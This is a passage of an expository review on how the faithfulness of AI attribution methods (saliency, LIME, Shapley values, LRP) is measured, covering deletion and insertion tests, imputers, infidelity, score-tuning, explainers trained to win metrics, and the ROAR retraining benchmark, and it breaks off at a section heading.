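# Comparing the Faithfulness of AI Explanation Methods Across Studies, and What an Accepted Evaluation Standard Would Require

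## How an explanation is scored for faithfulness

An attribution is a list of numbers that gives the contribution of each input feature of a machine-learning model to one particular output. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it as a vector $\phi(f,x)$. The model $f$ turns an input $x$ with $d$ features into a number $f(x)$, such as the probability of "cow", and the $d$ entries of $\phi$ divide the credit or blame for that number among the features. For images, researchers usually overlay the entries on the picture as a heatmap. In a typical use, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, examined why ResNet50, a standard image classifier, reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. Their heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suspected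 that the training photographs contained too few black sheep.

That diagnosis is useful only if the heatmap accurately represents how the model arrived at its output. Researchers call this kind of accuracy in an explanation faithfulness, or fidelity. It can't be assumed, because the dozens of existing attribution methods often contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means they rank the features in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated).

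### Convincing heatmaps that misreport the model

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In its example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nothing about it would make the judge doubt it.

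An image heatmap can easily look convincing without reflecting what the model has learned, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They compared heatmaps from several popular methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without access to the model, and some looked strikingly alike. They then replaced a classifier's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, which destroys everything the model has learned. The heatmaps from one method, guided backpropagation, did not change. With two other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers had been randomized, although the signs of the underlying numbers were no longer related to the original ones.

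A faithful explanation can also look absurd. If a classifier identifies cows by the grass they stand on, a correct heatmap highlights the grass. Scoring heatmaps against boxes that people drew around the cow would penalise that correct heatmap. Wang and Wang (2022) give an extreme example in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, using a linear model of handwritten digits, whose exact explanation can be computed from its weights. That explanation scored 100% on the pointing game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the human-drawn box. They then altered the weights of the top left pixel so that it added the same large amount to every digit's score. The model's accuracy stayed at 79.51% and the explanation was still exact, but its pointing-game score fell to 0%.

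People are poor judges of faithfulness. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluation, points out that someone looking at an odd heatmap cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. There is also usually no ground truth, meaning a known correct explanation to compare with, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. Researchers have, however, built some models and datasets for which the correct explanation is known.

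Everyone else has to use proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. In the most common proxy, the tester removes the parts of the input that a heatmap marks as important and observes how the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this assumes the parts contribute independently of each other, an assumption they decline to endorse. Because every explanation simplifies, they also expect none to be perfectly faithful, and they ask researchers to grade faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no.

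### Six methods and a toy model

Take a model with four features and the rule $f = 3A + B + 2C + 0D$. The input is $A=1$, $B=5$, $C=1$, $D=2$, so the output is 10. Setting a single feature to zero lowers the output by 3 for $A$, 5 for $B$, 2 for $C$ and nothing for $D$. Six attribution methods will recur in what follows:

- Saliency takes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Here it gives (3, 1, 2, 0).
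- Gradient times input multiplies each of those rates by the feature's value, which gives (3, 5, 2, 0).
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input, for instance all zeros, to the real one, and multiplies by the distance travelled.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through a network one layer at a time, with the total conserved at each layer, as *What is relevant in a text document?* describes.
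- LIME draws random samples around the input, fits a simple linear model to the outputs and uses its weights as the attribution.
- Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the gain in output from adding a feature over all the combinations of other features that might already be present.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values also give (3, 5, 2, 0) on this model when the reference is zero, but they generally differ on real networks.

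*Explaining by Removing* (2020), by Covert, Lundberg and Lee, counts 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, including LIME and SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods. A test that removes features therefore uses the same operation as many of the methods it tests, which is one reason to examine how it removes them.

### Deletion and insertion

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the paper that introduced LRP, first applied the idea to handwritten digits by flipping black and white pixels in order of their attribution and tracking the classifier's response. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended the test to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, and Petsiuk and colleagues gave it the form and names that most papers now use.

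To compute a deletion score, the tester runs the model on the full input and records the output. The tester then replaces the features with a filler value, here zero, one at a time from highest attribution to lowest, and records the output after each replacement. The score is the area under the curve of the output against the fraction of features removed, from 0 to 1. A low area means that the output fell sharply early on, so the highest-ranked features did matter. Insertion starts from an input that is all filler and restores the features in the same order, so a high area is better.

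On the toy model, gradient times input ranks the features in the order $B, A, C, D$. Removing them in that order lowers the output from 10 to 5, then to 2, then to 0. Saliency ranks $B$ third, after $A$ and $C$.

| Attribution | Order | Outputs in deletion | Deletion score | Outputs in insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | B, A, C, D | 10, 5, 2, 0, 0 | 3.00 | 0, 5, 8, 10, 10 | 7.00 |
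| Saliency | A, C, B, D | 10, 7, 5, 0, 0 | 4.25 | 0, 3, 5, 10, 10 | 5.75 |
| Average over random orders | any | 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5, 0 | 5.00 | 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 | 5.00 |

Gradient times input wins on both scores, and both methods beat a random order.

A tester can also remove the least important features first. For gradient times input, the order is then $D, C, A, B$ and the outputs are 10, 10, 8, 5, 0. This is the insertion curve read from right to left, because at each point the same features are present and the same ones are missing. The area under the curve is therefore the same too. This holds only if the tester uses the same filler in both directions.

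In the toy model each feature adds its own amount, so the two scores always sum to 10 and cannot disagree. They can disagree when features overlap. Suppose a dog detector adds 6 points if at least one ear is visible, 3 for the snout and 1 for the tail. One explanation ranks the features left ear, right ear, snout, tail. Another ranks them left ear, snout, right ear, tail. Under deletion, where lower is better, the first ranking scores 5.00 and the second 5.75, because the 6 points for the ears are lost only when both ears are gone. Under insertion, where higher is better, the first scores 6.50 and the second 7.25, because the second ear adds nothing when the first is already there. The scores disagree because the features don't contribute independently, which is very often the case in images and sentences.

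Deletion is also called pixel flipping, region perturbation, MoRF (most relevant first) and MIF (most influential first). Removal in the opposite order is called LeRF or LIF. The online catalogue of measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists further variants. AUPC is the area under the curve, AOPC is the area over it, and ABPC is the area between the two removal curves. Samek and colleagues used AOPC, for which high values are good, and stopped after replacing 15.7% of the image, so their numbers are not comparable with deletion scores, even with the scale reversed.

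Whether a higher score is better can vary even between metrics with the same name. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) plots the probability that the model's label flips instead of the probability of the label, so a high deletion score is good and a high insertion score is bad. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, mark MIF "higher better" beside an equation and "lower better" in a diagram on the same page. Some recent work, such as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area and reports a single number.

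### Filling the gap

Removing a feature is harder in most models than in the toy model because they have no setting for "absent". An image network needs a number at every pixel position, so the tester has to put something there. Blücher and colleagues name two exceptions: models built from decision trees, and transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches), some of which can leave features out. Testing any other model requires an imputer, a rule that fills in the removed feature. Papers also call it a baseline or an occlusion strategy.

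The imputer may fill the gap with black or the average colour, blur it, add noise, or use a generative model to create new content. A marginal imputer draws the filler without regard to the remaining features, while a conditional imputer takes them into account. In a table with columns for age and years in employment, a marginal imputer can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, which a good conditional imputer would avoid.

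That 20-year-old is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. The model still returns a number, but the number may reflect how unusual the input is. Petsiuk and colleagues give an example from insertion, where a classifier may report a balloon when an oval patch of a photograph is restored on a plain grey canvas. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) makes the general point that when performance drops after a removal, the tester does not know whether the cause is the lost information or artefacts of the removal.

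Samek and colleagues wrote that an ideal filler would remove the information, add no spurious structure, and keep the image close to real data. These aims conflict. Blur leaves an image fairly natural, but in their comparison of four fillers it failed to remove the information, and the classifier still recognised the scene. Petsiuk and colleagues had the same problem and chose black for deletion and a blurred canvas for insertion, so their insertion test is not simply their deletion test in reverse. The choice of filler matters even for linear models, for which Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that gradient times input gets the best possible deletion score when the filler is zero, and saliency does when the filler is added noise.

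Out-of-distribution inputs affect insertion more than deletion, because deletion starts from the real image and insertion starts from the artificial canvas. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of insertion's score came from strongly out-of-distribution images, while 80% of deletion's score accumulated before the images had drifted that far. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for this reason, and adds that sharply focused heatmaps score better under deletion and diffuse ones under insertion.

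Deletion can also give misleading scores. Wang and Wang ran pixel flipping on VGG-16, another standard image classifier, and compared random attributions with Grad-CAM, a method that builds heatmaps from a network's last convolutional layer. The random attributions made the classifier's score fall faster, probably because masked pixels scattered across a whole picture disturb the classifier more than one compact masked region does. The result does not justify concluding that random attributions explain the model better, and Wang and Wang did not draw that conclusion.

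### Predicting the size of the change

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. Multiply every attribution by a hundred and both scores stay the same. Another family of measures takes the numbers at face value: if an attribution gives $B$ a value of 5, removing $B$ should lower the output by 5. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity as

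$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi - \big(f(x) - f(x-I)\big)\right)^{2}\right].$$

$I$ is a perturbation, the amounts that the tester subtracts from the features, drawn at random from a distribution of the tester's choosing. $I^{\top}\phi$ is the drop in output that the attribution predicts, and $f(x)-f(x-I)$ is the drop that occurs. The measure averages the squared gap between them, so zero is perfect and lower is better. (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) puts a minus sign in front, so that higher is better.)

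Suppose $I$ sets one feature of the toy model to zero, with each feature equally likely to be chosen. When $B$ is chosen, the perturbation is 5. Saliency gives $B$ a value of 1, so it predicts a drop of 5. This is correct, as are its other three predictions, so its infidelity is 0. Gradient times input gives $B$ a value of 5, so it predicts a drop of 25. The squared error is 400, and averaging over the four features gives an infidelity of 100. Saliency did worse than gradient times input under deletion but does much better on infidelity.

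The problem is that the two methods use different units. Saliency gives the effect per unit of the feature, while gradient times input gives the effect of the whole feature. Yeh and colleagues recognized this and advise comparing the two kinds of attribution separately. If $I$ only records whether a feature was removed (1) or kept (0), gradient times input scores 0 and saliency scores 4. Sarpong and Commey argue more broadly that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods build in different assumptions. Their argument seems right for this toy model, at least.

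The perturbation plays the part here that the imputer plays in deletion, and it settles the winner just as firmly. Yeh and colleagues proved that vanishingly small changes to one feature at a time make the gradient optimal. Zeroing whole features one at a time makes occlusion optimal, the method that simply reports each feature's drop. Zeroing random groups of features, with a particular weighting of group sizes, leads to Shapley values. (For occlusion and Shapley values the optimum needs multiplying by the input first.)

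To compute faithfulness correlation, the tester removes random groups of features, adds up the attributions in each group, and takes the Pearson correlation between those sums and the drops in output. DFKI groups this metric with infidelity and with Sensitivity-n, an older version in which every group has the same size $n$. Because correlation ignores scale, attributions that are all ten times too large get the same score as correctly scaled ones. On the toy model, with groups of one feature, gradient times input scores 1.00 and saliency scores 0.37.

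### Comparing methods, models and studies

People use faithfulness scores to make different kinds of comparison, and evidence that the scores work for one kind does not show that they work for another. The differences are visible in the scores that Petsiuk and colleagues published for their own method (RISE) and three rivals on two image classifiers.

The most limited comparison is between explanation methods applied to one model in one study. The model, images, imputer and scoring rule stay fixed, and only the explanation varies. On ResNet50, the deletion scores were 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for a sliding grey window. Whatever the test's defects, these scores rank the four methods in that order, from most to least faithful under that set-up.

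Scores are harder to compare across models. RISE scored 0.108 for deletion on ResNet50 and 0.098 on VGG-16, so by that measure its explanations were more faithful on VGG-16. Its insertion scores were 0.727 and 0.666, which favors ResNet50. All four methods had better deletion scores on VGG-16, so only the insertion scores support Petsiuk and colleagues' remark that the values are better for ResNet50, which they find natural because it is the better classifier. Samek and colleagues had warned that the quality of a heatmap depends on the classifier as well as the method. Part of a difference in scores between models may have nothing to do with the explanations.

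Comparing rankings across studies means checking whether the order that one team found holds for another team with its own models and settings. Methods can keep the same order even when their scores change, as the four methods in the RISE experiments did across both classifiers and both measures. But one team chose the imputers, images and settings for all of those tests. A second team may fill the removed areas differently, remove larger patches or stop earlier. If it then reports a different order, readers cannot tell from the published scores alone which of those choices was responsible.

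## The argument for a shared measure, and the worry that it would be gamed

An obvious way to make results from different teams comparable is for every team to use the same test. The case for doing so is mainly about progress, and it runs like this:

1. Researchers justify a new attribution method by showing that it gets better faithfulness scores than older ones.
2. Each team picks its own imputer, patch size and scoring rule.
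3. Those choices affect which method wins, so results from different papers do not add up. If one paper finds that method A beats B, and another finds that B beats C under other settings, it does not follow that A beats C.
4. A measure that ranked methods consistently would make the papers comparable, and later work could build on earlier work.

Blücher and colleagues make this case for pixel flipping. They observe that papers commonly use it to show that a new method is superior, but that for practical reasons these papers try only one set-up. They hope a consistent measure will make future studies comparable and "foster sustainable progress toward a generally acknowledged understanding of XAI" (explainable AI). Stefanowski (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, writing that researchers keep adding methods while comparative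 studies remain few and use too narrow a range of measures. He likens this to the "illusion of progress" that the statistician David Hand saw in research on classifiers.

### How often researchers test explanations at all

Many papers that introduce an explanation method report no faithfulness score. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced such methods at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few example explanations that looked sensible. Some quantitative evaluation was included in 58%, and a user study in 22%.

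Quantitative evaluations often measured something other than faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues divide the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, and most of the papers that measured any of them measured only one or two. Coherence, or agreement with what people already believe, was among the most common and is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. In a slightly larger set of 361 papers, the reviewers list 31 that removed or restored features step by step. Those 31 papers did not share a scoring rule. They reported an average drop in log-odds, an area under the curve, the steepness of the curve, or the number of features needed to change the decision.

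Practice improved over the period, as the share of papers with quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with only anecdotes fell. The share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Older reviews had found much less evaluation. Adadi and Berrada's 2018 review found it in 5% of papers, and a review by Nunes and Jannach found it in 21% of 190 papers from 1990 to 2017. Nauta and colleagues warn that their own choice of venues may explain part of the difference. Newer counts are scarce. In 2026, Stefanowski repeated a figure of 5% from a review of 381 papers, which seems to be Adadi and Berrada's 2018 count.

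People who apply these methods to practical problems test them even less. *What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) examined 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied a model to a task and described it as explainable because they used an explanation method. Of these, 152 (81%) did not evaluate the explanations at all, although even a case study would have counted. Of the 102 papers that used the SHAP software library, 92 reported no evaluation. The sample contains only open-access papers that mention SHAP or LIME, so the true rate across applied work could be different, but it would have to be much lower to be reassuring.

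A shared measure cannot make studies comparable if they report no numbers. It might help indirectly, because running an accepted, ready-made test is easier than designing one. But Mainali and Weber argue that an explanation needs testing for the users, task and field that will rely on it, and no general score can do that. The argument from progress therefore applies best to papers that propose and compare methods.

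### What ImageNet had that explanations lack

Image classification, for example, advanced with a common test. The test uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people have labelled with the objects in them. Teams train classifiers on some of the photographs, run them on others, and report how often the answers match the labels. Because everyone uses the same photographs and labels, a team can compare its result with one that another laboratory published years earlier.

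The analogy fails because of how the labels are kept separate in image classification. Whether a photograph shows a kite does not depend on any classifier, and the classifier does not see the label when it answers. Zhou and Shah (2022) point out in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that faithfulness tests involve no such hidden information. Computing a deletion score requires only the model, the input and the explanation, and an explanation method already has the first two. The method can therefore score its own heatmap, adjust it, and repeat until the score stops improving. A classifier with the same advantage would have the ImageNet test labels and could score 100% without recognising anything.

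A deletion score also needs more interpretation than an accuracy score. A classifier with 90% accuracy on ImageNet gives the right label for 90% of the test photographs. A good deletion score shows that the output fell quickly when the tester replaced certain pixels, but we need a further argument to conclude what the model relied on in the original photograph.

This does not rule out a standard. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) suggests a more encouraging precedent in differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Like faithfulness, it has no set of correct answers to check against, but after years of competing proposals, researchers settled on a definition whose consequences they could prove. That seems a better model for faithfulness than ImageNet, although it depends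 much more on getting the definition right.

### Choosing the settings to suit a method

Without an agreed set-up, a researcher can look for one that makes a favoured method win. Blücher and colleagues remark that an adversary could in principle promote any method this way. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tried this with LRP, saliency and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling.

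They used four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) and ImageNet. The score was the area under the deletion curve, so lower was better. They allowed themselves only settings that were already common in published work:

- three sizes for the group of pixels removed at each step;
- three fillers, namely Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blur;
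- attributions either rescaled to a common range or left as they were.

That makes 18 combinations per dataset. Changing only the filler could change which method ranked first. On MNIST with uniform noise, saliency came first with 20.23, followed by KernelSHAP (23.94) and LRP (25.19). With blur, LRP came first with 19.31, followed by saliency (22.96) and KernelSHAP (24.87). A paper could report either result without its set-up seeming odd to a reader.

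Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched for settings in two ways. When they looked for the best score for one method at a time, the scores fell by 66% to 82%. Much of this drop probably reflects a change in scale. Removing more pixels at each step means fewer steps, and the published scores appear to be areas under the curve that were not divided by the number of steps. In one of their MNIST results, for example, all three scores are about half of what they were under the usual settings, and the methods rank in the same order.

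The more informative search was for settings that favoured one method over the other two. The table shows which method scored best in each case.

| Dataset | Usual settings | Tuned for LRP | Tuned for saliency | Tuned for KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
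| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

On PneumoniaMNIST, any of the three methods could come first. Across all four datasets, three of the eight attempts to promote a method that was not already first succeeded. On ImageNet, saliency always stayed ahead, but its lead over KernelSHAP shrank from 3.79 points to 0.45, partly because all the scores fell. A dishonest researcher choosing among these 18 combinations could therefore not have promoted every method, but would have had a fair chance of promoting a given one. An honest researcher who happened to pick one of the combinations would have had the same chance of publishing an unrepresentative ranking. The experiment did not measure how often either happens.

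As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every allowed setting and taking the average, which they call the Mean Resilience Rank. Over the four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41, where lower is better. Saliency came last even though it had ranked first on three of the four datasets under the usual settings. The gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is far too small to matter, given how much the ranks varied from setting to setting.

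Averaging removes the incentive to search for a lucky setting, but Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Someone still has to decide which settings to allow, and a bad decision could make manipulation easier. The computation grows quickly with the number of methods and settings. The ranks also depend on which methods are in the comparison, so they cannot be compared across tasks, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants results to accumulate. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest addressing this with an open database of results obtained under standard conditions.

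### Building an explainer to win the test

If everyone used the same settings, researchers could not choose the ones that made their own method look better, but they would know exactly what to aim at. Goodhart's law is usually taken to mean that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Not everyone in the field sees this as a danger, and Nauta and colleagues regard training models to do well on measures of explanation quality as the most promising direction for research.

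If a score represents the quality of an explanation, one can search for the explanation with the best score. Zhou and Shah did this in 2022 for a classifier that predicts the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. They combined text versions of deletion and insertion into a single score, where higher is better. The average sentence had 19 words, which can be ranked in far too many ways to try them all, so they used beam search, building the ranking one word at a time and keeping only the 100 best partial rankings at each step.

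The search scored 0.720, against 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method tested, and 0.006 for random rankings. It was also slightly faster than LIME. When it kept only one partial ranking at each step, it still scored 0.697 and took less than a tenth of LIME's time.

Photographs have too many pixels for this kind of search. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, a paper from October 2026 by a team at the University of Copenhagen, trains a second neural network to produce the heatmaps instead. The team's method, Ra-NEM, exploits the fact that the insertion score is an average:

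$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and $x^{(k)}$ is the input with only the $k$ highest-ranked features present and a filler everywhere else. Computing all $d$ terms for every training image would take far too long, but a few randomly chosen values of $k$ give an unbiased estimate. At each training step, the second network produces a heatmap, the team keeps the top $k$ pixels for six such values of $k$, and the network adjusts to raise the classifier's output for the original class. Keeping or dropping a pixel is all-or-nothing, which gives the network no gradient to learn from, so the team uses a smooth approximation to compute the adjustment. The classifier does not change during training. Once trained, the second network explains an image in about four milliseconds.

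The team scored Ra-NEM and eight other methods by insertion minus deletion. Ra-NEM came first on three of four classifiers, with 0.607 on ResNet50 against 0.568 for RISE, the runner-up. On VGG-16 it came fifth, with 0.395 against 0.532 for RISE, so training for a score does not guarantee the best result on it. The team's explanation is that most of the other methods work on each image individually, while Ra-NEM has to predict a heatmap for an image it has never seen. The team also says that, to its knowledge, it is the first to optimise the insertion and deletion curves directly. Zhou and Shah had done so for text four years earlier, so the advance lies in the training procedure and in making it work for photographs.

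Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, aimed at ten faithfulness measures at once. For each input, they generated explanations with a range of existing methods, removed near-duplicates, and discarded any explanation that fell below a threshold on any measure. They then trained a network to imitate the remaining explanations. Later in training, they gradually switched to a second goal, essentially to maximise faithfulness correlation.

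They then compared DeepFaith with existing methods on the same ten measures, across twelve tasks using images, text and tables. DeepFaith had the best average rank on ten tasks and tied for best on the other two. Both training stages mattered. On one ImageNet task, the deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.127 with both stages, 0.185 with imitation alone and 0.380 with the correlation goal alone.

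Guo and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to trust the result. They prove that an explanation that is optimal for the correlation measures, for every choice of feature groups, is also optimal for deletion, insertion and the remaining measures, and they propose using this explanation in place of the missing ground truth. But the proof assumes that such an explanation exists, and often it does not. For example, the dog detector from the previous section adds 6 points for at least one visible ear, 3 for the snout and 1 for the tail. Only the order ear, snout, tail, other ear achieves the best possible insertion score of 7.50. Its deletion score is 7.00, while the best possible deletion score is 5.00. No ranking is optimal for both measures, so the proposed ground truth does not exist for this model.

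### More faithful, or only better at the test?

Optimising a score can produce a correct explanation. On the toy model with features $A$ to $D$, a search for the best deletion score would find the correct order, $B, A, C, D$. Optimising becomes harmful when the model's response to altered inputs is a poor guide to what it relied on in the original one. A word might change the output drastically in one oddly truncated sentence and hardly matter in any other, yet a search for the best score could still rank it highly. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, cites 2024 work by Wang and Wang in which optimising a removal test gave sequences of changes that maximised the effect on the output but departed from the aim of reflecting the model's behaviour.

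Zhou and Shah looked for this problem in their own explainer and concluded that the evidence largely dispels it as a worry. On other removal measures, the explainer did about as well as its rivals or better. For instance, it needed to delete 25.2% of the words to change the classifier's decision, compared with 28.1% for LIME. When they added random noise to the rankings, its scores fell only slightly faster than those of other methods.

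Their most informative check used information that the explainer did not have. They randomised the labels of the reviews, inserted words or sentences that gave the new labels away, and retrained the classifier, which then had to rely on the insertions. They scored each explanation by the share of inserted words it ranked at the top. When the insertions were single words, the search and LIME both found all of them. When the insertions were sentences, the search found 92% of the words and LIME 84% if only one class had insertions, but the search found 67% and LIME 72% if both classes had them. In a third version, which replaced common words throughout the review, SHAP did better than the search.

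I read these results less favourably than Zhou and Shah do.

Optimising for the score did no obvious harm, but the search's clear lead on the target measure did not make it clearly better at finding the words that the classifier used. Plain gradients had the worst target score of any real method (0.218), yet they found 70% of the inserted words when both classes had inserted sentences, slightly more than the search did.

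The Copenhagen team answers the objection mainly by arguing that training and scoring are too varied for the network to specialise in one narrow version of the test. Ra-NEM trains with three fillers and a random number of visible pixels, and the final score combines two curves with different fillers. The argument has some support. In a test that used black and blur on the ConvNeXt classifier, a version trained only with noise scored 0.465, against 0.468 for the version trained with all three fillers. Ra-NEM also changed the classifier's decision by removing less of the image than its rivals did, and its heatmaps changed when the team randomised the classifier's weights, as they should.

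This evidence does not quite settle the matter. Counting how much of an image must be removed before the decision changes is another removal test, and passing the randomisation check shows that a heatmap depends on the model, but not that it depends on it in the right way. The team is careful to present direct optimisation as principled on the assumption that faithfulness, as these curves define it, is desirable. DeepFaith is harder to defend, because it was evaluated on the same ten measures used to select its training examples. Doing well on ten measures is harder than doing well on one, but all ten work by removing features and could share the same blind spots.

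Someone who controls the model can raise the score without changing the explanations. Hsia and colleagues added a component to text classifiers that recognised when an input was a fragment produced by the test and gave whatever output would score best. Predictions and explanations for ordinary text stayed the same, but the scores rose sharply, so the increase did not reflect more faithful explanations. Randomly highlighted words on the modified classifier could even outscore real explanation methods on the unmodified one. A standard would therefore have to consider who controls the model as well as who designs the explainer.

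For results to accumulate as Blücher and colleagues hope, a measure has to be both consistent and valid. It is consistent if reasonable changes to the set-up do not change how it ranks methods, and valid if a higher rank means a more accurate account of what the model relied on. Consistency does not guarantee validity, since ranking methods alphabetically would give the same order in every laboratory. Researchers can test for consistency by varying the settings, which is how Blücher and colleagues arrived at their own proposal, symmetric relevance gain. Validity is harder to establish because it requires evidence independent of both the measure and the explainer, such as the words that Zhou and Shah planted in film reviews.

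## Retraining, careful pixel filling, and a test on more models

One way to keep images with missing pixels from being out-of-distribution is to train the classifier on such images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and called their test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Other researchers later found that ROAR was itself biased and designed ROAD, a test that corrects the bias and needs less computation. When another team tried ROAD on other models and datasets, the results were much less consistent than promised.

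### Remove and retrain

ROAR has five steps:

1. Train a classifier as usual and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, for instance the top 30%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat for other percentages, and train several times at each one, because training is partly random.

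A low accuracy is good. It means that the heatmaps picked out pixels that even a classifier used to holes could not do without.

Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A ResNet-50 retrained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. About five-sixths of the original fall therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, and the rest from missing information.

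Three popular methods (saliency, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than a random ranking on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (birds), whatever percentage of pixels was removed. The same methods had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of 15 noisy copies of an image, was no better than random either. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than random. They take the mean square and the variance of the 15 heatmaps, respectively, instead of the average.

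ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three datasets, at five percentages and in both removal orders, which made 540 altered datasets. They trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 rounds of training. Few teams have the computing power for this. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five percentages with three rounds each, which is still 120 rounds, and had to use the small images of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too much computation.

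### Explaining the data instead of the model

A more basic objection is that ROAR scores an explanation of one model by training others. The classifier in the earlier example recognises cows by the grass under them. If we remove the grass from every picture and retrain, the new classifier will learn to recognise the cows themselves. Its accuracy will be only slightly lower than the original's, so the heatmap that correctly highlighted the grass will get a bad score.

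Hooker and colleagues admit that the retrained model is not the one that produced the heatmaps. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If it does not fall, either the pixels were useless to the model or other pixels carry the same information. They expect to detect such redundancy by removing more pixels until accuracy drops sharply. That would show that the cow and the grass are interchangeable in the data, but not which one the original classifier used.

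Their own check on artificial data illustrates the difficulty. Each example has 16 features,

$$x_i = \frac{a_i z}{10} + d_i\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon_i}{10},$$

and the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. The coefficients $a_i$ are zero for twelve of the features, so only four carry any trace of $z$. The rest is noise, and one noise term, $\eta$, is common to all 16. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the features in what they considered the worst possible order, starting with the twelve. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if this were a good ranking. Under ROAR it stayed level until all twelve were gone, which they took as evidence that ROAR is right and the older test wrong.

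But a linear model fitted to these data by least squares will give weight to the twelve features, because they help it estimate the common noise and subtract it from the other four. The model did rely on them, so the older test correctly showed a fall in performance. After retraining, the new model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone, so removing the twelve does not hurt its performance. ROAR correctly found that the data allow the task to be done without the twelve features, even though the original model used them.

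*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) calls these two kinds of explanation model-centric and data-centric, and leaves ROAR out of its benchmark because ROAR can only assess the data-centric kind. *GANMEX* (2020) makes a similar distinction but uses ROAR anyway. Sarpong and Commey still count ROAR among the more defensible measures because it explicitly controls for the change in the data. That is fair if the aim is to find out which features a task requires, but the objection seems decisive to me if the aim is to explain a particular model.

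### How a hole can give away the answer

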